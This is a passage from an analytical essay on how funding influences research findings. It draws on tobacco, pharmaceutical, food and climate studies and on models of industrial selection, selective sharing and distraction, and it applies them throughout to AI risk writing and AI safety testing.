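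Readers may also be unsure whether the payer is selecting reports. Suppose they think it equally likely that the payer releases three reports at random or releases three favourable ones whenever it can. They should then end up at 57 percent, much closer to the selective case than to the random one. A payer releasing reports at random would rarely release three favourable ones, so getting three is a sign of selection.

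### Forecasts, witnesses and derivations

Writing on AI risk resembles this example when readers have to take a result on trust. A donor could pay several groups to forecast when AI will overtake people, then publicise only the earliest dates. A company could run many safety tests and publicise only the most reassuring results. A polling group could ask ten questions and send journalists the answers to three, though publishing the full questionnaire and all the answers would mostly solve that problem.

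Expert testimony is harder to judge because somebody has to choose the experts. A committee that hears three alarmed professors may not know how many calmer ones the organisers passed over. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed. The ties don't prove that the panel was wrong about anything, but they give readers a reason to ask how the UN chose the panel's members and whose views it left out.

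The calculation also implies that publishing unfavourable work is evidence against selective sharing. Open Philanthropy published David Thorstad's sceptical review of Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, which a funder that released only favourable work would not have done. One such case can't show how the funder treats everything it pays for, but it is better evidence than a statement that the funder welcomes criticism.

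This arithmetic doesn't apply to a derivation that the reader can follow in full. The numbers in the table are the same whoever pays for them. Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI system reasons to protect itself is less exact, but a reader can still check each step and look for a case where it fails. The reader doesn't need to know who funded Omohundro to do this, and naming a donor doesn't refute the argument. An argument of this kind also doesn't get stronger when a donor pays ten people to restate it.

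Many of the best-known arguments about AI risk are part derivation and part forecast. Carlsmith gave probabilities to six premises and multiplied them to get roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Anyone can check the multiplication, but one of the six numbers was his estimate of a 40 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. A reader with no independent view on that question has to decide how far to trust Carlsmith's judgment, so it is reasonable to ask who employed him and whom else his employer asked.

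## How far payment shifts findings in tobacco, medicine and food research

Asking who employed Carlsmith is useful only if employers affect what people conclude, and a reader also needs to know by how much. A single report can't show this, so researchers in public health, medicine and nutrition have collected many studies of the same subject, sorted them by funder and compared their conclusions. Their estimates of the funding effect range from 4 percent of a rating scale to an odds ratio of 88, though the second effect is smaller than that number suggests.

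### Reviews of passive smoking

The odds ratio of 88 comes from *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998), a study of 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. A review article assesses existing research and adds no new data. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

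Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of those were written by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, affiliation was the only factor that predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, while a risk ratio divides the plain percentages. To turn 88.4 into percentages, a reader needs to know how many of the 106 reviews had affiliated authors, and the other figures come close to fixing that number. If there were 31, then 29 found no harm and 2 found harm, which gives odds of 14.5 to 1. The other 75 reviews split 10 to 65, or 0.154 to 1. Dividing 14.5 by 0.154 gives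 94, close to the adjusted figure of 88.4. (With 30 affiliated reviews the answer would be 191, and with 32 it would be 62.)

So about 94 percent of the reviews by affiliated authors found passive smoking harmless, against 13 percent of the others. That makes the affiliated authors seven times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times. Bero, a specialist, made a similar mistake in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, writing that reviews finding no harm were "about 90 times more likely" to have tobacco funding than reviews finding harm. On the same reconstruction, 29 of the 39 reviews finding no harm had tobacco funding, against 2 of the 67 finding harm, so the first group was about 25 times as likely to have it.

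The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5, because only about two affiliated reviews found harm. But if the rate for unaffiliated authors is 13 percent, even the bottom of that range implies a rate of 72 percent for affiliated authors.

All these reviewers could read much the same published research, so unpublished results are unlikely to explain the gap. The reviews that found no harm also weren't noticeably worse in quality. Either tobacco money swayed the reviewers, or the companies gave it to people who already doubted the danger, and the counts would look the same in both cases.

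Some evidence from outside the counts shows that sponsors sometimes altered findings. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer, and the tobacco industry replied that he had classified some smokers as non-smokers. According to Bero, tobacco companies then paid for a Japanese study to support this argument, and one of their law firms managed it. An industry consultant published the results as sole author. E. Yano, one of the Japanese researchers, had kept the original data and reported that the paper left out results that didn't help the industry's case. Using all the data changed the conclusion. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how the conclusions of another industry-funded paper shifted. These cases don't show how much of the gap between 13 and 94 percent is due to such interference.

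The industry argued that the independent reviews, not its own, were distorted, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Bero calls this argument invalid, because about a fifth of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported no statistically significant effect. However, she found that these articles took about two years longer to be published. That delay skews the evidence available to a reviewer at any given time, so the industry was partly right, but the bias is hardly large enough to explain why its reviewers disagreed so sharply with other reviewers.

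### Drug trials

A reviewer decides which studies to emphasise and how much doubt to express. A drug trial leaves less room for judgment, because the researchers assign treatments at random and usually measure standard outcomes.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies were favourable on each measure, these risk ratios would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies had favourable results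 and 67% had favourable conclusions.

The evidence on side effects came from four papers and was too limited to be useful. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been either less favourable than the others or far more favourable.

Lundh and colleagues found no sign that sponsored studies used worse methods, at least by the standard checks. Sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies, so some of the bias probably entered during the write-up.

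*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on whether statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, protect arteries. The studies without company money found larger benefits, yet 18 of the 19 studies with company money reached conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. Perhaps a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants accurate measurements, even if it also likes favourable conclusions.

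A comparison like Cochrane's can't rule out the innocent explanation that companies pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, addressed this by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. The trials tested 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The first analysis covered 509 published trials, according to ScienceBlog.

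Her example is the antidepressant Effexor, which its maker, Wyeth, tested against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are very few, and a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time.

The full sample is much stronger evidence. A drug looked 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer. Its involvement also raised the chance of a statistically significant improvement from 24 to 34 percent, and the chance that the drug came out best in its trial from 39 to 67 percent.

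Oostrom also tested some of the explanations. Trials of the same drugs under different sponsors were similar in length, dose, number of patients, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, so the companies don't seem to have rigged those features. But the gap shrank when she added unpublished trials, and she concludes that unpublished results explain most of it. The gap was also smaller for trials that researchers had registered in advance. This is selective sharing on a large scale, which can happen even if every trial is honest.

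Sponsors might still have made other choices that favoured their drugs, because Oostrom could compare only the features that the trial reports recorded. She also found that companies tend to test more effective drugs and to choose weaker competitors for them. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials therefore mixes the funding effect with real differences between drugs. She roughly estimates that 10 percent fewer psychiatric drugs would win approval if regulators discounted sponsored results properly, though some regulators may already do so.

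### Food research

As with cigarettes, independent researchers have linked sugary drinks to harm, and the companies that sell them would like people to doubt the link. In 2013 Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined 17 systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that reviewers with soda industry funding have been much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity, though 17 reviews are too few to measure such a gap precisely. In 2016 Chartres, Fabbri and Bero looked at nutrition studies more broadly and got a weaker result.

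Some food studies find no statistically significant effect of funding, but this can be because the sample was small. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. Conclusions were positive in 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80 percent) and 7 of the 11 with other funding (64 percent); the remaining 16 had no clear funder. The risk ratio is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for favourable results in medicine. With only 11 trials in one group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the study gives no reason to think that infant formula is an exception.

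*Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science* (Rao, 2021) covers 22 whole grains, foods that almost everyone considers healthy. Rao, of the University of Chicago's business school, gathered research abstracts on these grains and paid online workers to rate the claims about health in each as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Five people rated each abstract. Rao then compared about 3,400 abstracts, allowing for the grain, the year and the topic.

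Industry-funded abstracts scored 0.083 higher on average, on a scale from −1 to +1. Rao reports this as 4.1 percent, which is a share of the scale's full range, not an increase in the number of favourable papers. When she counted ratings as either positive or not, industry-funded abstracts were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to be positive.

Almost all of the difference came from corn, rice and wheat, where it was 8 to 9.5 percent of the scale. Rao describes these as the grains with the heaviest industry funding, which is true by number of papers but not by share. Oats had the highest share, with companies funding 13 percent of the abstracts, yet the difference for oats nearly disappeared after adjustment. If company funding always made abstracts more positive, the oat abstracts should have shown a clear difference.

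Rao then compared abstracts that the same researchers had written on the same topic with and without industry money. This rules out the possibility that companies simply found optimistic authors. Across all grains, the industry-funded abstracts scored 3.6 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. For corn, rice and wheat alone, the difference was 12 percent and statistically significant. But this came from only 288 abstracts, and the main analysis had already found an effect for these three grains. Oddly, the stricter comparison also produced the larger number. The result suggests that money can change how the same person writes, but it needs repeating on other foods.

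Even then, the funding may not have changed the findings themselves. Industry-funded abstracts were about 14 words longer, and Rao thinks the extra words often explained what a result meant for human health. A rater paid 15 cents per abstract might well have scored that explanation as good news. The industry-funded papers also had slightly more citations and used randomised experiments more often, so they don't look like shoddy work.

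Companies also did not seem to favour topics on which independent research was already positive. This test was crude, though, because Rao defined each topic by a single keyword. A company could still choose the most promising question within the topic "cholesterol", or fund only the project that an author expected to go well.

### Why the measurements differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how the effect is calculated. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports an odds ratio of 2.9 for results that favoured the sponsor. Such results appeared in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies and 80 percent of trials with mixed funding, a risk ratio of 1.15. When most studies in both groups are favourable, an odds ratio can make a modest gap look large. The table puts five comparisons on the same scale. The drug figures are Oostrom's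 adjusted estimates, and the others are unadjusted.

| Outcome | Less or no industry involvement | More industry involvement | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review finds passive smoking harmless | 13% | 94% | 7.0 | 94 |
| Psychiatric drug is the best in its trial | 39% | 67% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Infant formula trial has a positive conclusion | 64% | 80% | 1.26 | 2.3 |
| Animal study has a conclusion favouring a statin | 75% | 95% | 1.26 | 6.0 |
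| Highly cited trial favours its sponsor | 80% | 92% | 1.15 | 2.9 |

The infant formula trials and the statin experiments have the same risk ratio but very different odds ratios. The passive smoking reviews stand out on both measures, so the choice of measure can't fully explain why they differ from the others.

Reviews probably show a larger effect because reviewers have more freedom. Someone running a trial has to report how many patients recovered, while a reviewer can decide that forty studies are unconvincing. The funder's motive also matters. Tobacco companies needed experts to say that a harmful product was harmless, a conclusion most independent reviewers rejected. A cereal company has less to gain from influencing research on whole grains, since independent abstracts were already positive on average.

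These explanations are plausible, but the studies can't separate them. The passive smoking study and the whole-grain study differ in subject, in the kind of article they examined, and in how they defined a tie to industry. Barnes and Bero counted any known involvement with tobacco companies, while Rao looked at who had funded each paper. A long relationship with an industry may well affect an author more than a single grant does.

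Company-funded studies reach more favourable conclusions on average, but a sponsored result is not necessarily inflated. Company-funded animal studies found smaller benefits from statins than other animal studies did, and company funding made no visible difference to abstracts about oats. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they write that researchers with industry support have "consistently" produced work that suits industry better.

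### What a study of AI risk writing would need

Funding could have a large effect on AI risk writing, because much of it consists of reviews, forecasts and arguments, which leave at least as much to the author's judgment as a review of passive smoking does. That effect would have to be measured, since we can't simply apply these ratios to AI. Abdalla and Abdalla's figures don't measure it, because they cover company ties but not conclusions.

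A study of how funding affects findings on AI risk would need a sample that doesn't build in the result. Papers from AI safety workshops would come mostly from people who are already worried, and a search for "AI hype" would find mostly sceptics. A better sample would include every paper or report that answers a particular question, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century, wherever it appeared. If the funding effect were as large as the one in the passive smoking reviews, a few dozen papers would be enough to detect it. If it were closer to the gap between 64 and 80 percent in the infant formula trials, the study would need about 120 papers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

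The researchers would also have to decide in advance which conclusion suits which payer. This is easy when the payer is a drug company. A donor who fears extinction presumably prefers high estimates of the risk, and a venture capital firm invested in AI start-ups presumably prefers low ones. But Anthropic might benefit from a paper calling AI dangerous and also from one calling its own models safe, so each paper would need separate scores for the size of the danger, the date it might arrive, the need for regulation and the safety of a named company's systems.

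Scorers should not know who wrote or paid for a paper. Removing names and acknowledgements might not be enough, because AI safety researchers have a recognisable vocabulary and tend to cite each other. Having scorers guess each paper's funder after scoring it would show whether the blinding had worked.

The hardest part would be separating payment from prior belief. Rao's method of comparing the same author with and without funding would help, but a researcher may become alarmed about AI first and then apply to a donor who shares the alarm. As with MATS, comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would be more convincing, especially if the study had a record of what both groups believed when they applied. Donors would have to cooperate, since they hold the applications and scores.

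Oostrom's method would work best for tests of AI systems. If a developer and an outside group ran the same safety test on the same model, the model could not explain any consistent difference between their results. Such a study would also need to include unpublished tests, because unpublished trials explained most of the gap between sponsors in psychiatry. Donors' public lists of grants would help outsiders find projects that never produced a report, but AI companies publish no equivalent list of their internal tests.

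Measuring a gap between industry-funded and independent findings would still not be enough to tell which side was right. Rao treats research without industry money as the unbiased standard, but admits that independent researchers may have biases too. This shortcut is reasonable for research on oats, but for AI the obvious comparison group would include university researchers who dislike the technology and some who hope to work for the companies that build it.

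## How honest research misleads when money decides who is heard

Funders can change what a field concludes without changing any researcher's mind, by giving money to researchers who already agree with them. The philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argue that drug companies did this in cardiology in the 1980s, and that patients died as a result.

### Industrial selection

At that time many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. As Holman and Bruner (2017) recount in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, researchers disagreed about how to test the idea. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so they looked good on the cheaper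 test.

The companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. Researchers with generous company funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their test gradually became the standard, even for people who took no company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. The lowest estimates of the deaths they caused are in the tens of thousands.

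Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with the companies, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone. They call what happened *industrial selection*, which means changing what a field finds by funding researchers whose methods or views already suit the funder.

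A history like this can't rule out that the money influenced researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model that excludes that possibility. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug that succeeds 45 percent of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. Each measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better to some than to others. In every round they test whichever option they think is better, then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

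If a researcher's method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48 percent of the time, the company pays for extra trials. The money never affects how anyone weighs evidence. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials.

Even small grants made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants had a bigger effect. The funded researchers ran more trials, so their colleagues saw more misleading results, and they also trained more newcomers. When everyone used the same method, the grants had no such effect because the company had no basis for favoring one researcher over another.

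Public money could make the problem worse if a government agency funded the most productive researchers, because the company had often made them productive. The agency did better when it ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could identify those trials. They also object that no real company knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. In their own model, the company has to learn this from experience and still overturns the scientific consensus. Giving out some grants at random seemed to counteract the bias.

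These models represent the company only as a rule for choosing whom to fund. A charity that followed the same rule would have the same effect, so industrial selection does not require a profit motive.

### A hiring example

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A donor pays for 15 new posts a year and fills them with people from outside the field who share that expectation. Nobody leaves or changes their mind.

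| Years of hiring | Expect catastrophe | All researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 35 | 115 | 30% |
| 2 | 50 | 130 | 38% |
| 3 | 65 | 145 | 45% |
| 4 | 80 | 160 | 50% |

A journalist who surveyed the field before and after might report that more researchers had come to see AI as dangerous. Surveying the original 100 again would correct the mistake, because still only 20 of them would expect a catastrophe.

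Worried researchers' share of the papers could grow more than their share of the posts. If the new posts involved no teaching and their holders wrote twice as much as everyone else, worried researchers would write 64 percent of the papers. If newcomers also took their views from the people who trained them, about half of them would be worried even after the donor stopped funding new posts.

The donor in this example could end up hiring believers without intending to, and without wanting to mislead anyone. It might ask a committee to choose the most insightful applicants. Committee members who expect a catastrophe will probably be impressed by an applicant who has noticed the same dangers, and may suspect that a sceptic has missed something. The donor could test for this by having a few sceptics score the same applications.

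A milder preference has a smaller effect. If only 40 of the 60 people hired expected a catastrophe, the share after four years would be 37.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but a training programme that grows as quickly as MATS did could shift opinion in a small field in a similar way.

### Selective sharing

In the earlier example, the payer commissioned ten reports and released three. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows that a payer can get a similar result without commissioning anything.

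In one model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. Policy makers start out doubtful about it and hear from some of the scientists directly. A propagandist reads every result and shows the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence over the scientists. Yet under many conditions the scientists become more than 99 percent sure that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers become almost certain that it is worse.

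The propagandist relies on other people's experiments giving misleading results by chance. Suppose the old treatment works 50 percent of the time and the new one 55 percent, and each scientist tries the new one on ten patients. In about 26 percent of these studies, the new treatment will fail more often than it succeeds. If twenty scientists each run one study a round, the propagandist will have on average about five misleading results to share each round. With 100 patients in each study, the share of misleading studies falls to about 13 percent, and with 1,000 patients it is less than a tenth of 1 percent.

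Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because policy makers have time to listen to only a few of them, while the propagandist can search all their work for misleading results. A long debate can also do harm, because if the propagandist's results outweigh what policy makers hear from scientists, every extra round moves policy makers further from the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues then gave the propagandist a research budget. The best way to mislead people with it was to run the smallest possible studies and publish only those in which the treatment failed. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish about 450 of them. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, especially in a large field with small studies. Those results cost the propagandist nothing and don't have a company's name on them.

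The policy makers in this model, whom Weatherall and colleagues call rational, are more gullible than they need to be because they treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. Policy makers who suspected selection could discount what they heard, as readers of the three reports could. The model's policy makers also sometimes count one study twice, when they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern.

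A version of selective sharing can also happen by accident, without a profit motive. In another set of simulations, a journalist replaced the propagandist and, to be fair, reported one result supporting each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

A donor that sincerely publicises the reports it finds most convincing may therefore mislead people too. The donor could even be right to leave out a report it thinks is badly argued. A donor does intend to mislead when it knows a report is sound but suppresses it because the findings would weaken its case.

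Both sides could find support in tests of the same AI system. Suppose the system misbehaves in one run out of ten, and many groups each test it ten times. About 35 percent of the groups would see no misbehaviour, and about 26 percent would see it at least twice. Using only genuine results, the developer could publicise the tests with no misbehaviour, and a campaigner could publicise those with the most.

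### Industrial distraction

The tobacco companies' research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work probably helped protect people from asbestos, but it also gave the cigarette makers something else to blame. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use the title phrase to mean funding or sharing accurate research on other causes so that a product's own harm gets less attention. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which paid for research on exercise and weight.

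In one of O'Connor and Freeborn's models, a reader considers two possible causes of rising obesity. The reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that sugary drinks are a cause and, independently, a 40 percent chance that inactivity is. Their results are consistent with obesity having a 10 percent chance of rising if neither is a cause, 80 percent if only one is, and 90 percent if both are.

Imagine 1,000 countries that match the reader's beliefs. Drinks and inactivity are both causes in 240 of them, and obesity rises in 216 of those. Drinks alone are a cause in 360 countries, where obesity rises in 288. Inactivity alone is a cause in 160, where it rises in 128, and neither is a cause in the remaining 240, where it rises in 24. Obesity therefore rises in 656 countries, and drinks are a cause in 504 of them, or 77 percent, so a reader who learns that obesity is rising should become more suspicious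 of drinks.

Suppose Coca-Cola pays for good research that proves inactivity is a cause. The reader can then set aside the countries where inactivity isn't a cause, which leaves 344 with rising obesity. Drinks are a cause in 216 of these, or 63 percent. The reader has learned nothing new about drinks, but has lost most of the extra suspicion of them that the rise in obesity had justified.

Yet 63 percent is the correct answer on the evidence this reader has. The model explains how accurate research can shift blame, but not why the public would end up with a false belief. O'Connor and Freeborn answer that people hear too much about inactivity and too little about drinks. If the company's publicity kept readers from hearing about studies that directly linked drinks to obesity, they might stay at 63 percent when the full evidence would have brought them close to 100.

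The shift in blame also requires that each cause can produce the harm on its own. If sugary drinks caused obesity only in inactive people, proof that inactivity matters would make a reader more suspicious of drinks.

A company can also draw attention to the side effects of a policy it dislikes. Wind turbines kill birds, and politicians backed by the oil and gas industry have emphasized this, although fossil fuels harm birds more. Similarly, an AI company could pay for accurate research on how much safety rules would cost start-ups. A third kind of distraction is to promote a remedy for the harm. This usually involves false claims, as it did with cigarette filters, because a remedy that worked would solve the problem.

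Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that technology companies already use distraction to shift blame from their products to their users. They cite a study in which Facebook, now Meta, argued that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm. An AI company could do the same by funding good research on the criminals who misuse its systems, so that people ask less about why those systems are so easy to misuse.

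The model gives less support to the complaint that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. Sugary drinks and inactivity are rival explanations for the same rise in obesity, but a possible future catastrophe doesn't explain why a hiring system discriminates today. It is a separate claim that warnings might compete with present harms for attention or money.

O'Connor and Freeborn define industrial distraction by its purpose, so unlike selection, it requires an intent to mislead. If a company funded the same research on exercise out of concern for people's health, that would not count. But O'Connor and Freeborn add that the values of scientists and journalists can unintentionally give the public an equally lopsided picture. A donor who sincerely believes that AI systems escaping control are the greatest danger might fund only research on that, leaving people poorly informed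 about accidents with more ordinary causes.

### What the models take for granted

In the selection and sharing models, the funder never learns anything about the question being studied. Holman and Bruner's *The problem of intransigently biased agents* examines an extreme case, in which one participant whom no evidence can persuade joins a group of honest researchers and prevents them from ever reaching the truth. Real funders sometimes change their minds, as Holden Karnofsky did about AI risk. A funder that would stop supporting a view if the evidence turned against it is less dangerous than the funders in these models. But this safeguard is weak if most of the funder's evidence comes from people it funds.

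The models also give different answers about how much contact researchers should have with one another. When a propagandist targets researchers, close contact helps them resist. Weatherall and colleagues found that when the target is policy makers, close contact among researchers helps in some conditions and does harm in others. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* (2025) reports that close contact among scientists made the public less likely to favour the right theory, unless people had an "affinity bias", in which case a moderate amount of contact was best. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2017) reports that some findings about contact between researchers depend on the modeller's choices.

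The models overlap too much to count as several independent confirmations. Bruner co-wrote the papers on selection and sharing, Cailin O'Connor co-wrote those on sharing and distraction, and the selection and sharing models both adapt earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. The model by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto is a better check because it uses a different method, and its results also show that selection can mislead a field. None of these simulations can show how often this happens in practice.

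### Funding a neglected truth

Selection can also help a field reach the truth. If a charity in 1980 had funded only cardiologists who counted deaths, it would have chosen researchers for their methods, as the drug companies did, and it might have saved thousands of lives. In the hiring example, the share would rise from 20 to 50 percent whether the original 20 researchers were right or wrong.

Defenders of AI safety donors can also argue that the field was not neutral before the donors entered it. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), competitive grants may make views in a field more uniform, so that researchers miss errors a more varied group would have caught. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses models to show that research in a field can become more cautious even if its members never decide that caution is best. If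 universities were ignoring AI risk for reasons like these, the donors may have corrected an existing bias.

This defence is strongest when few people hold the view. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) note that researchers who all hold the same theory may never explore a better one, but also that a field can do harm by taking too long to agree on a theory that works. A donor who keeps a minority view alive gives others a chance to test it, which has some value even if the view turns out to be wrong.

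The benefit does not last if the donor keeps hiring the same way. After four years, the field in the example is evenly divided, and both sides have plenty of people to check the other's work. After twenty years, 320 of its 400 researchers expect a catastrophe, the same 80 percent majority that the sceptics had at the start. A donor who wanted the question tested would by then fund sceptics.

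## Climate research, with money on both sides

Models of research funding show how money could mislead a field, and the climate dispute is a real case with money on both sides. Oil companies and conservative foundations paid for doubt about climate change, while environmental foundations paid for campaigns to stop global warming. Weather stations, ships and satellites kept recording the temperature throughout the dispute.

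### What Exxon projected and what it said

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming in private and in journals while the company questioned it in public. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate those forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues.

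For each projection, Supran and colleagues compared the predicted rate of warming with the rate observed up to 2019. They called the two consistent if the 95 percent confidence interval of the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, were consistent. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12, or 83 percent, were consistent. Their summary therefore gives a range of 63 to 83 percent.

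Vague forecasts pass this test more easily because their error bars are wide. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which is 100 percent for a perfect forecast and zero for one that does no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's models averaged 72 percent, compared with 69 percent for a set of 18 academic and government projections.

Exxon's managers saw some of these forecasts. A 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them included a graph implying that carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would cause 1.3°C more warming than at 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said "We do not really know" how the effects of those two concentrations would differ. Company documents from 1979 to 1985 predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, but in 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited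 its ability to judge the human role in warming. A 1988 memo had recommended emphasising that uncertainty.

As in the tobacco case, internal papers contradicted public statements. But five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, the first from 1985, so an outsider with access to a university library could have noticed the contradiction.

Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly criticised ExxonMobil over climate change, funded the study by Supran and colleagues. Supran and Oreskes disclose in the paper that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. Anyone can repeat the temperature comparison, but the team selected the public statements by hand, so these ties are a better reason to check that selection.

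### Adding up the opponents' money

Exxon also gave money to groups that disputed the science or opposed climate policy. In a 2014 paper, "Institutionalizing Delay", the sociologist Robert Brulle used tax records to show that 91 such think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations had a combined income of just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010.

That sum was the organisations' whole income, though some news reports treated it as the amount spent on climate denial. Many of the organisations also worked on taxes, health care or other subjects, as Brulle acknowledged. The foundation grants he could identify came to $64 million a year, about 7 percent of the total, and not all of that was for work on climate.

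Brulle and colleagues later extended the count to 2018. According to CSSN, a network of climate scholars where Brulle is research director, they found that funding grew from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018 and that 74 percent of contributions came from unidentified sources. The two counts must include different things, because even the 2018 figure is below the earlier average. Neither measures how much anyone paid for doubt about climate science.

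For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts that 164 organisations had produced over two decades and used software to sort them into themes. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to publish polarising texts, and they emphasised different themes from those without it.

In a companion paper, Farrell (2016) compared these texts with news coverage and political statements. His software turned the themes of each text into a list of numbers and scored how closely two lists matched. A high score doesn't show who influenced whom, because a think tank and a newspaper will use many of the same words when they write about the same bill.

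Farrell (2019), in *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, studied the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors. He searched its publications and event programmes from 1997 to 2017 for the names of 116 organisations that had spread misinformation about climate change. Slightly more than half had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations, which are linked to the oil and chemicals company Koch Industries. The funded organisations together appeared about 95 times a year, and the others together fewer than 10 times. About two-thirds of the funded organisations appeared at least once, compared with 8 percent of the others.

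Some of this gap reflects size, because richer organisations appeared more often regardless of who funded them. Corporate funding still predicted more appearances after Farrell allowed for assets, age and other factors, but for organisations the result was barely statistically significant. Even a mention in a magazine article counted as an appearance. Farrell leaves open whether donors sought out these groups or the groups sought out donors.

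A tighter link between particular funders and particular claims has proved hard to establish. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* reports an attempt to match the two using Brulle's financial records, which left only 14 observations.

### Adding up the environmentalists' money

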